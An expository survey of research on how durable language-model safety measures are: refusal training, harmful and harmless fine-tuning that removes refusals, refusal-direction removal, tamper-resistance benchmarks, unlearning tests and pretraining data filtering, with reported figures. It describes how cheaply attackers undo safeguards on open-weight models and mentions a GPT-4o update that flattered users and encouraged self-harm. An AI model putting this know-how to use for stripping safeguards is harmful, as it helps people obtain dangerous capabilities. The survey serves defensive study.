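Answering multiple-choice questions correctly also shows only limited competence. The model only has to recognise the correct answer, and it may sometimes do so by noticing which option looks out of place. A person who wanted help would need the model to produce the answer, adapt it to their circumstances and correct its own mistakes, often over many steps. Compliance tests don't measure these abilities either, since a judge can count a reply as compliant even when its advice would not work.

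Small losses that a short test would miss can matter a great deal in a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, assuming it never recovers from an error. At 93% per step, it succeeds only 23% of the time. A change from 95% to 93% could easily look like noise on a benchmark.

Some evidence suggests that safety training can cause losses of this kind. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) studied four reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that solved about 90% of problems on one mathematics test and 80% on a harder one. Retraining them with SafeChain made them safer but lowered their accuracy by about 20%, even though the training data included extra reasoning problems. The paper suggests that the safety data may have interfered with the models' reasoning or suppressed it. If the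 skill was suppressed, it would still be recoverable, but we can't determine from the drop in accuracy which of the two happened.

The order of training can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, models showed much less general ability after learning first to refuse unsafe requests and then to decline questions beyond their knowledge, but not after learning the two in the opposite order. The paper attributes the drop to a broad tendency to hold back responses, which would again mean that the models still had the ability but failed to show it.

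Removing a model's safeguards can also damage its abilities, which makes it harder to estimate how skilled the model was before. When Dombrowski and colleagues retrained models to comply, the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models, while accuracy on WMDP stayed almost the same. A retrained model that performs badly on a long harmful task may therefore have lost the skill during retraining, so its failure would not show that the released model lacked it.

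A base model is also a poor comparison for long tasks, because it would fail many of them for reasons unrelated to safety. The fairest test would be to give two copies of a base model the same post-training, but without the safety data for one of them, and compare them on long harmless tasks that need the same skills as harmful ones. "Unchanged" reasonably describes what short tests show about factual knowledge, but without this comparison it is only a guess about skill at long tasks.

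### Changed dispositions

Safety fine-tuning is meant to change a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. It does so for harmful requests, but it also affects responses to harmless ones. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 6.0% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. It refused 59.6% after supervised safety training and 34.4% after preference training. A large increase is not inevitable, since Gemma-2-9B refused only 0.8% after training with reasoning about safety.

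Later training can also hide the tendency to refuse. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* describes a reasoning model built from a safety-trained chat model. The model gave harmful answers to more than 40% of the requests on one benchmark, and the paper argues that the reasoning training had masked the earlier safety behaviour without deleting it. If so, the tendency to refuse can survive in suppressed form, as the toxic tendency did in GPT2-medium.

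Refusal rates are a poor measure of how dispositions change in agents, which act on a user's behalf by running programs or using accounts. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) separates three properties of an agent's action: whether it accomplishes what the user intended, whether it stays within the authority the user granted, and whether it resists manipulation by an attacker. A count of refusals and compliant replies mixes competence with resistance to attack and omits authority. An agent that refuses to delete a file and one that tries to delete it but fails would look equally safe. The paper also cites a case in which a model trained to resist attacks acted less safely than the model it was built from, so a higher refusal rate doesn't guarantee that an agent's other dispositions have improved.

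## How long refusals last once weights are public

A released model's refusals last until someone pays to undo them, so their durability is a form of tamper resistance. One can measure it as the cost of the cheapest change that makes the model comply without making it much less capable:

durability = min cost(c), over all changes c with compliance(c) ≥ a and capability(c) ≥ (1 − ε) × original capability

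The evaluator chooses the thresholds *a* and ε, and can measure the resources a change requires in training examples, training steps, money or hours of skilled work. The condition on capability rules out changes that stop refusals only by ruining the model's capabilities. Because durability is a minimum, a single change that works with little effort proves that durability is low. A failed attempt proves much less, even if it used many resources, because an untried change may work with fewer.

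The developer of a closed model can compensate for refusals that are easy to remove. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Developers also can't enforce filters or monitoring on copies of an open-weight model that other people run. Only one person has to remove the refusals, since everyone else can copy the altered model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

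### How harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023, researchers reported that brief fine-tuning weakened chat models' refusals even when the training data were harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They took the released chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and made two more versions of each, one with 256 extra refusal examples and one with about 10,000. They then trained all six models on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The table shows how often another model judged their answers to harmful requests unsafe, and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

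| Model | Extra refusal examples | Harmful answers, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6 → 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5 → 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 10,000 | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0 → 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 10,000 | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7 → 68.7 |

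The extra refusal examples initially eliminated the remaining harmful answers but gave little protection against later training on harmless data. A second harmless dataset produced similar results, with 64.5% to 79.6% of answers harmful.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. That is fair for Qwen, which lost three to five points on MMLU, but Llama lost 14 to 16, so the training seems to have damaged Llama more broadly. Harmless training can also do less damage than this. When the researchers used a common method that restricts how far the weights can move, the released Llama gave harmful answers only 2.4% of the time after 100 examples, and its MMLU score hardly changed. After 5,000 examples it gave harmful answers 44.8% of the time, so the restriction slowed the loss of refusals but didn't prevent it.

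An earlier explanation held that a few unusual examples in a harmless dataset pull the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 examples that conflicted least, by two measures of conflict. Llama still gave harmful answers 53% to 71% of the time, usually less than with random examples but far more than before training. Conflict therefore affects how much safety the model loses but isn't needed to cause the loss.

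Their own explanation is that the model still recognises harmful requests after the training, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. Part of the evidence is a measure of sensitivity. Let *g* be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to some of the weights, and take the average over many harmful requests:

F = E[ g gᵀ ]

The largest eigenvalue of *F* measures how much a small change to those weights in the most sensitive direction can affect the refusal. After 100 harmless examples, this value had risen 11.2-fold in the last layer, compared with only 1.2-fold for science questions.

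This rise may be more a result of the lost refusals than a cause of them. Under the training signal formula above, the gradient grows as a token becomes less likely, so a model that has stopped refusing will have larger gradients for refusals, whatever made it stop. That does not explain why the value rose in the last layers while it kept falling in the middle ones, so the location of the rise may still be informative.

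The researchers also copied activations from the model before the harmless training into the model after it. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This copy would restore the preference wherever the damage lay, because the model does almost nothing after the last layer except convert its activation into token scores.

A similar experiment points to earlier layers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied six chat models that had lost their refusals through training on harmful examples. Supplying the original model's activations at a layer between half and four-fifths of the way through restored many of the refusals. Much of the damage was therefore in earlier layers, since the later ones could evidently still produce a refusal from the right input. The location of the damage may depend on the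 training data, which differed between the two studies.

### Whether lost refusals are still there

Guo and colleagues found that training on ten examples of refusals brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero in both model families. They take this as a sign that training on harmless data had left the safety-relevant representations intact. The experiment lacks a control, though. A model that had never learned to refuse might also learn to do so from very few examples, in which case fast relearning would be weak evidence that the representations had survived.

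Starting the replies with a short apology, without any retraining, cut the share of harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. But Qi and colleagues had achieved a similar result with the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety fine-tuning to preserve.

Probes have the same problem. In the six models that Lee and colleagues trained on 100 harmful examples, a probe fitted to the original model still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995. But probes they fitted to three base models scored between 0.907 and 0.944, close to the 0.946 to 0.976 for the corresponding chat models. The signal therefore comes mostly from pretraining, and its survival shows that a model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, as it could before refusal training.

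### Fixed refusals and explained refusals

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trace the fragility of refusals to the wording of the examples that models learn from. They found that half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful requests began with the same few words, while only about 1% of its answers to harmless requests shared the most common opening. They argue that a stock refusal is an "outlier", a response that the model would otherwise be unlikely to produce and that hardly depends on what the user asked.

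Researchers trained Llama-3-8B to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or an explanation written for each request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, reproducing both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. Learning the fixed refusal therefore looked much like memorising an arbitrary string.

The training signal showed a similar pattern. Before training, the average loss per token was 6.74 for the fixed refusal, 7.09 for an arbitrary string and 1.23 for the tailored explanations. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.1% and 29%. The gradient was about eight times larger for the fixed refusal than for the explanations, which means that a fixed refusal forces a larger change on the model. The difference in probability predicts this gap, so the gap is not separate evidence.

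To compare how well the refusals lasted, they next trained three base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, using different answers to the harmful requests. They then trained each model on another 10,000 harmless examples. The table gives the rate of harmful answers before and after this last stage.

| Base model | Fixed refusals | A chat model's usual answers | Explained refusals |
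|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Explained refusals left the fewest harmful answers in every model, but they also started with the fewest. Dividing the share of safe answers after the last stage by the share before it accounts for this difference. By this measure, the models kept 50%, 18% and 35% of their safe answers with fixed refusals, in the order of the table, and 58%, 33% and 61% with explained refusals. Explained refusals therefore lasted better than fixed ones, though the advantage was modest in Qwen. Their advantage over a chat model's usual answers is less clear, because those kept 68%, 33% and 50%.

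Explained refusals are longer, more varied and closer to what the base model would write anyway, and the experiment does not test these differences separately. Answers to which the original model assigned higher probability tended to last better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67 within each of the three settings but only 0.28 across all of them together. With preference training, the benefit was only two to four percentage points after further training.

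Zhang and colleagues also tested the remedy that Qi and colleagues had proposed for refusal training that mainly affects an answer's first words. It trains models on harmful answers that break off and turn into refusals. They report that it reduced the loss of safety during further training but made the models somewhat less safe overall. With fixed refusals, the three models kept 67%, 18% and 80% of their safe answers, compared with 50%, 18% and 35% without the remedy. But the Qwen and Llama models started with fewer safe answers when trained this way, and the three models ended up giving harmful answers 76%, 85% and 82% of the time, about as often as without the remedy. With explained refusals, all three models ended up giving harmful answers more often than they did without it.

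### Whether spreading refusal out makes it last

If refusal is easy to remove because it depends on few dimensions, spreading it over more of them might help. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested this in a version of OLMo-2 with one billion parameters. The study takes the activations for harmful requests, subtracts the average for harmless ones, and measures how widely the results spread with a quantity called stable rank:

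sr = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The σ² values, ordered from largest to smallest, each measure how much of the total lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 1 if all the activations shift along a single line, and 4 if they spread equally over four directions. In this model it was between about 1 and 3.

Labunets connects the low value to repetitive training data. The same formula, applied to the first words of the refusals in a training set, reduces to 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of refusals that begin with the most common word. A set in which every refusal starts with "I" scores 1, and one with 16 equally common openings scores 16. Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and ended each training run once the model refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable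 rank was higher and removing the refusal direction prevented fewer refusals.

That is encouraging, but the test covered only removing one direction. Someone could remove several directions or train the model further, and the study did not measure the effect of either. Labunets accepts that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) instead train the model to refuse even when its refusal direction is missing. They argue that many adversarial prompts work by suppressing that direction, so removing it during training can stand in for a wide range of them. Their method, ReFAT, made three models considerably more robust to adversarial attacks and needed less computation than earlier kinds of adversarial training.

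A related approach, extended-refusal training, teaches models to give a fuller justification before they refuse. Zhang and colleagues report that it made refusals more robust to removal of the refusal direction. This fits their own results with explained refusals, although resistance to this edit is not the same as resistance to further training.

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training and trains it to behave safely despite the disturbance. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that this concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B. They compared the ordinary chat model with one trained this way and another trained with disturbances to its input vectors. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless requests in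 the model with latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the ordinary model. Layer 14 of 32 was the most sensitive layer in all three models, so refusal also stayed in the same place.

The researchers then removed each model's own refusal direction and gave each model 520 harmful requests. The model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of them, the ordinary model 20.4%, and the model with disturbed inputs 38.1%. The small difference between the first two may be due to chance. Latent adversarial training did help when the researchers removed a direction computed from the ordinary model, but anyone with the weights can compute the model's own direction instead. The model with disturbed inputs refused most often even though its refusals were spread over about as many directions as the ordinary model's, so the concentration of refusals in a few directions does not fully explain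 the results.

Some researchers have proposed protecting the layers where refusal takes place. Lee and colleagues tested this by keeping the layers they had identified unchanged during training. With a few harmful examples in the training data, the protection preserved many refusals, and in Llama-3.1-8B it worked with ten examples but not with 25. With 100 examples, refusals fell to nearly zero in all six models because training changed the remaining layers. The protection also raised the share of answers that were safe without being refusals from 7% to 30%, and many of these contained legal or ethical warnings. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could use this method against accidental contamination, but it offers no protection once users control the training.

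### How researchers measure tamper resistance

These defences are hard to compare because their developers tested them on different models, with different attacks and different measures of harm. *TamperBench* provides a common test, which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. They scored harm from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

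The limit on lost capability makes a large difference. Without it, one of the most harmful-looking results came from a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped refusing but was unlikely to be much help to anyone, because its accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, all 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74. They included versions of Llama-3-8B defended with ReFAT and latent adversarial training, so making refusal robust to changes in activations did not make it robust to tampering in general. TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst case by 0.12. But the defended model's accuracy was 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. The capability limit doesn't account for this loss, because it compares each tampered model with the same model before tampering.

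Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models. Four of the defences changed the average harm score under deliberate attack by no more than 0.04 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and two others badly damaged the Llama models. Some defences did better against a much weaker attack that used little training and mostly harmless data. One of these, once tuned for the weaker attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence in this comparison, tuned or untuned, left a score of at least 0.82.

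*TamperBench* measures how harmful a model becomes after a fixed amount of search, whereas durability is defined by the least effort needed to make it harmful. Two models with the same score could differ in how many of the 40 configurations succeeded, and so in how much skill or luck an attacker would need. The average score over several methods gives some idea of this. For example, the chat version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under deliberate attacks and its base version 0.84. In the Llama family, the chat versions scored higher than the base versions, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied.

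### Why resistance wears off

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker keeps training the model. They first reviewed fifteen defences and found that nearly all either try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour or let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process.

Many of the defences that try to block learning protect the model against limited changes. In one version, the developer chooses weights θ that minimise the worst loss after any change δ up to some size *r*:

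min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ + δ)

Here *L* is low when the model refuses harmful requests and remains useful. Suppose *r* is 1 and each step of later training moves the weights 0.005 farther from their starting point. The protection then covers at most 200 steps and guarantees nothing after that. A developer could double *r*, which would probably make the model less useful, but an attacker would only have to train for twice as many steps.

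Developers have to choose a defence before release, and the other options have similar limits. Some train the model to withstand a short simulated attack, but this gives no assurance about a longer one, and attackers choose how long to train. Others scramble the activations for harmful requests, but later training can build new ones. Others link harmful learning to a loss of general ability, but nothing maintains that link once users control the weights.

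Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models and trained each defended model on harmful examples for up to 3,375 steps, at three speeds. They measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1 at 21 points during training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. An increase as small as 0.022 counted, but the average increase was 0.372.

In most runs, harm rose during the first third of training, the same period as in the undefended model, so the defence did little to delay it. For Llama-3.1-8B at the fastest training speed, the six defended models finished with harm scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

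One defence, VAA, withstood attack on one model, Zephyr-7B, where harm never rose above 0.069. But the defended model was already less capable at release, averaging 0.425 on four tests of general ability, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. On Qwen3-8B with the same defence, harm rose to 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the score expected from guessing. The defence partly succeeded in that case, because the attacker's more compliant model was probably of little use.

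Each run used a single random seed, and all used the same harmful data. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the general pattern than for the ranking of the six defences. A longer run might also have broken the defence that held.

### Thousands of steps or hundreds

Developers of defences often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best results confirmed by outside testers show models withstanding only several hundred steps of such training.

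Part of this gap may come from a difference in units. A training step usually processes several examples, so a model that withstands 400 steps of eight examples each has withstood 3,200 examples. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with steps on both sides, which makes the gap look larger than in the original.

Most of the gap between developers' and outside testers' estimates probably comes from how each group tests. A developer usually tries a few attacks with a fixed amount of training and reports that they failed. This doesn't establish the least effort needed to break the defence, because an attack the developer didn't try might need less. Zloczower and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation of two defences, in which changing the random seed, the training software or the data was enough to overturn the developers' conclusions. Outside testers have more reason to look for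 attacks that take little effort. Their estimates are also only upper limits, so the figure of several hundred steps may fall further as more people search. Simple attacks still defeated many defences in May 2026, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

Even if the developers' figures are right, the protection would add little to an attacker's costs. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but they consider it unclear how big. They also knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

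*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) found that refusals are not always harder to remove from newer releases than from the models they replaced.

Refusals that are easy to undo still stop people who use a model as released, and some of the defences help when a little harmful material gets into someone's training data by accident. The evidence so far suggests that someone who sets out to remove the refusals can do so in minutes or hours. A developer who wants longer protection might try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the absence of information at release does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

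## Removing the knowledge instead of training the refusal

If someone with the weights can undo a refusal within hours, a developer may prefer a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a dangerous request usefully, even when it complies. On this view, an open-weight model stays safe only if it lacks the dangerous capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the main argument for this view, which is that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

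Someone may still be able to teach a model a capability that has been removed. A model that lacks a single fact can learn it from one sentence. Removing knowledge therefore protects a model only if the missing material is hard to collect or slow to learn.

Developers can try to remove a capability from a finished model with further training, called unlearning, or to prevent the model from learning it by filtering the relevant text out of the training data.

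### Unlearning and the relearning test

Machine unlearning uses a "forget set" of material that the model should lose and a "retain set" of material that it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the forget set less predictable, the reverse of normal training. Gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set, so that it minimises

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

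where α sets how much weight to give to the knowledge worth keeping. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) instead disturbs the activations for text on the unwanted subject and keeps them steady for other text. Developers can also train the model on wrong answers.

After unlearning, a model does badly on questions about the forget set, but the knowledge may be gone or just harder to reach. One way to check is to train the model on the forgotten facts and see how quickly it relearns them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that this test usually has no baseline for how long a model without the knowledge would take, and that the training may simply teach the answers again.

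Their test avoids both problems by dividing the facts into two groups, *T* and *V*, neither of which can be inferred from the other. For example, knowing the dates of some 20th-century events is little help in dating others. The developer applies unlearning to both groups, and the tester then retrains the model on *T* and asks about *V*. If accuracy on *V* returns, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

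The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where *I* is mutual information. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. This is the standard of perfect concept erasure, applied to a model's weights instead of its activations.

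Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The questions covered dates of events, unrelated academic subjects, and hazardous knowledge (from WMDP, with overlapping questions removed). Each time, they retrained the unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 test questions after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

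The recovery rate slightly overstates the attacker's success because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 80% on questions with four options. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 70.4%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores leaves 45.4 out of 55, or 83%, so most of the knowledge had still survived.

Retraining restored much of the model's knowledge of dates even when the researchers had applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%. The need to preserve other abilities therefore does not fully explain why the unlearning methods failed.

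Results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. Testing an unlearning method on facts a model has only just learned can therefore make the method look better than it is. The result also suggests that what a model learns late in training may be easier to remove. Refusal is usually learned late too, which may partly explain why it is so fragile.

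A high recovery rate is strong evidence of suppression, but a low rate doesn't prove removal. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering *T* would not uncover *V*. Deeb and Roger tried a mild version of this by making a model hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test worked in that case. The test does not work for skills, because nobody can divide an ability such as programming into two unrelated halves.

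Deeb and Roger also note that probes can fail to find the unlearned information in RMU models even though jailbreaks can bring it out. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone, as it is in concept erasure when a nonlinear predictor recovers an erased attribute.

### Unlearning since 2024

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a more recent method called circuit breaking, both alone and with latent adversarial training. To erase any linearly encoded information about harmful text, circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations for that text are perpendicular to the original ones, while its activations for harmless text stay the same. On multiple-choice questions about biological hazards, circuit breaking lowered accuracy more than filtering the training data did.

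The researchers then trained the protected models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject, and the protection quickly stopped working. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the new training could not have taught the models the answers, so they must still have had the knowledge.

Post-training methods still had this weakness in November 2026, when *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) described unlearning after pretraining as easy to undo quickly. An alternative is to train a new model from scratch to imitate an unlearned one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites evidence that this can match a model trained only on harmless data, probably because the new model learns from the old one's outputs and does not inherit the weights in which the knowledge was hidden. But the developer has to pay for a second pretraining run, which removes much of the appeal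 of unlearning.

### Filtering the training data

Casper and colleagues link the case for filtering to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtering targeted knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge about biological threats but is not very dangerous itself.

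The filter had two stages. The first searched for words on a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents about the subject. Over 90% of the training documents contained too few of these words to need further checks. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts and a language model, then selected which of the remaining documents to discard. Filtering therefore used less than 1% of the computation used for training.

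O'Brien and colleagues also tried a cruder version that skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which used more instructional and specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

A model can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the answers side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline.

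The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. That is more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring back any of the knowledge.

This result is encouraging, but an attacker would still need little computing power, since each of these training runs took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good training text may be the larger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that suitable text might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. Truly hazardous material could be harder to collect than the relatively harmless substitute they used.

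The experiment also does not measure how much training it would take to relearn all the removed knowledge. If the discarded documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main part of pretraining. Much of that was probably harmless biology, but the attack used less than 1% as much text, and a larger collection might have restored more knowledge. The models were also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the standard WMDP biology questions. A more capable model might learn faster from the same text.

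### When the prompt supplies the missing information

Filtering limits what a model knows, but the model can still use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another model, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when they could see the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but no combination of defences held up when the models were trained further and then given the same open-book test.

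How much this matters depends on what information is available. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the answer, a person could find it without the model. That point is more reassuring for isolated facts than for long tasks, where a model might combine many sources and apply them to a particular problem. Their questions did not test that kind of help, because they were easy for a non-expert who had the abstract.

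For closed models, the same limitation can be useful. A developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. The developer of an open-weight model can't control which documents users give it.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. Earlier studies found that models trained on such filtered data were sometimes easier to jailbreak.

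They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. A model can be rude or attempt a harmful task without such knowledge, and it may need examples of harmful behaviour to learn to recognise and avoid it. If this is right, filtering training data can make a model less competent at harmful tasks without much effect on how often it complies with harmful requests, so developers would still need refusal training.

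Teaching models false information worked less well than leaving the true information out. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberate errors about the subject to the final phase of pretraining. This often raised scores on the hazard test, perhaps because the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Safety during pretraining in 2026

More recent work tries to make filtering more precise or combine it with other kinds of training. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, because discarding a whole document over a few unwanted passages wastes good data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), they found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. The trend is promising, but those models were far smaller than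 the ones that cause most concern.

The protein paper studies models of biological sequences, whose developers already rely on filtering. Evo 2's training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open's exclude many viral proteins. Nobody had tested how well this filtering resists tampering, so the researchers pretrained protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering to measure how much computation it takes to recover the lost capability.

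Glarou and Jaggi ask whether a developer can make missing knowledge harder to add later than filtering alone does. While pretraining a model on filtered data, they periodically applied gradient ascent on medical text to make the model worse at predicting it. They then counted how many tokens of medical text the model needed before it could predict new medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens as one trained only with filtering. Larger models had a better trade-off between this protection and performance on other text.

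A model that simply lacked the knowledge should learn it about as quickly as the filtered model did, so something besides the missing knowledge must be slowing this model's learning. That obstacle is useful, but an attacker may find a way of training that avoids it, as has happened with other tamper-resistant training. The model might then learn about as quickly as the filtered one.

Pretraining can also teach a model to monitor itself. Li and colleagues insert a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each segment of pretraining text, and end the text after an unsafe segment. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter models resisted jailbreaks and further training better than conventionally trained ones. But this method leaves the knowledge in the model, and Li and colleagues designed it for closed models.

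The filters developers ordinarily use may be much less specific than those in these experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data, and leaves harm-specific detection to future work.

The table compares the three main approaches.

| Approach | What it mainly changes | How researchers test recovery | What is known about durability |
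|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Whether the model attempts a harmful request | They alter the model, then measure compliance and general ability | Hossain and colleagues found that refusals did not persist in any of 21 open-weight models |
| Unlearning after pretraining | How easily the model can reach the knowledge | They retrain it on some forgotten facts and ask about unrelated ones, or train it on unrelated text | Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88% for facts from pretraining |
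| Filtering before pretraining | What the model has a chance to learn | They train it on the missing subject, or supply the information in the prompt | O'Brien and colleagues found resistance up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, but filtered models could use information in the prompt |

An attacker can undo refusal training or unlearning without text that contains the hazardous knowledge, because the model already has that knowledge, but has to find such text to undo filtering. This is probably the main practical advantage of filtering, and it is largest for knowledge that is rare or secret.

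### Kimi K3.1 Pro and capabilities that follow from general skill

Moonshot tried something similar with a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), its model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training scaled up. Moonshot traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both but kept general coding skills.

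Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which allows a comparison. Each model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, in a controlled environment. Constantin reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%.

Cutting the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still gained 47.7 percentage points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without the cuts. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore remained without the data that was thought to have produced it.

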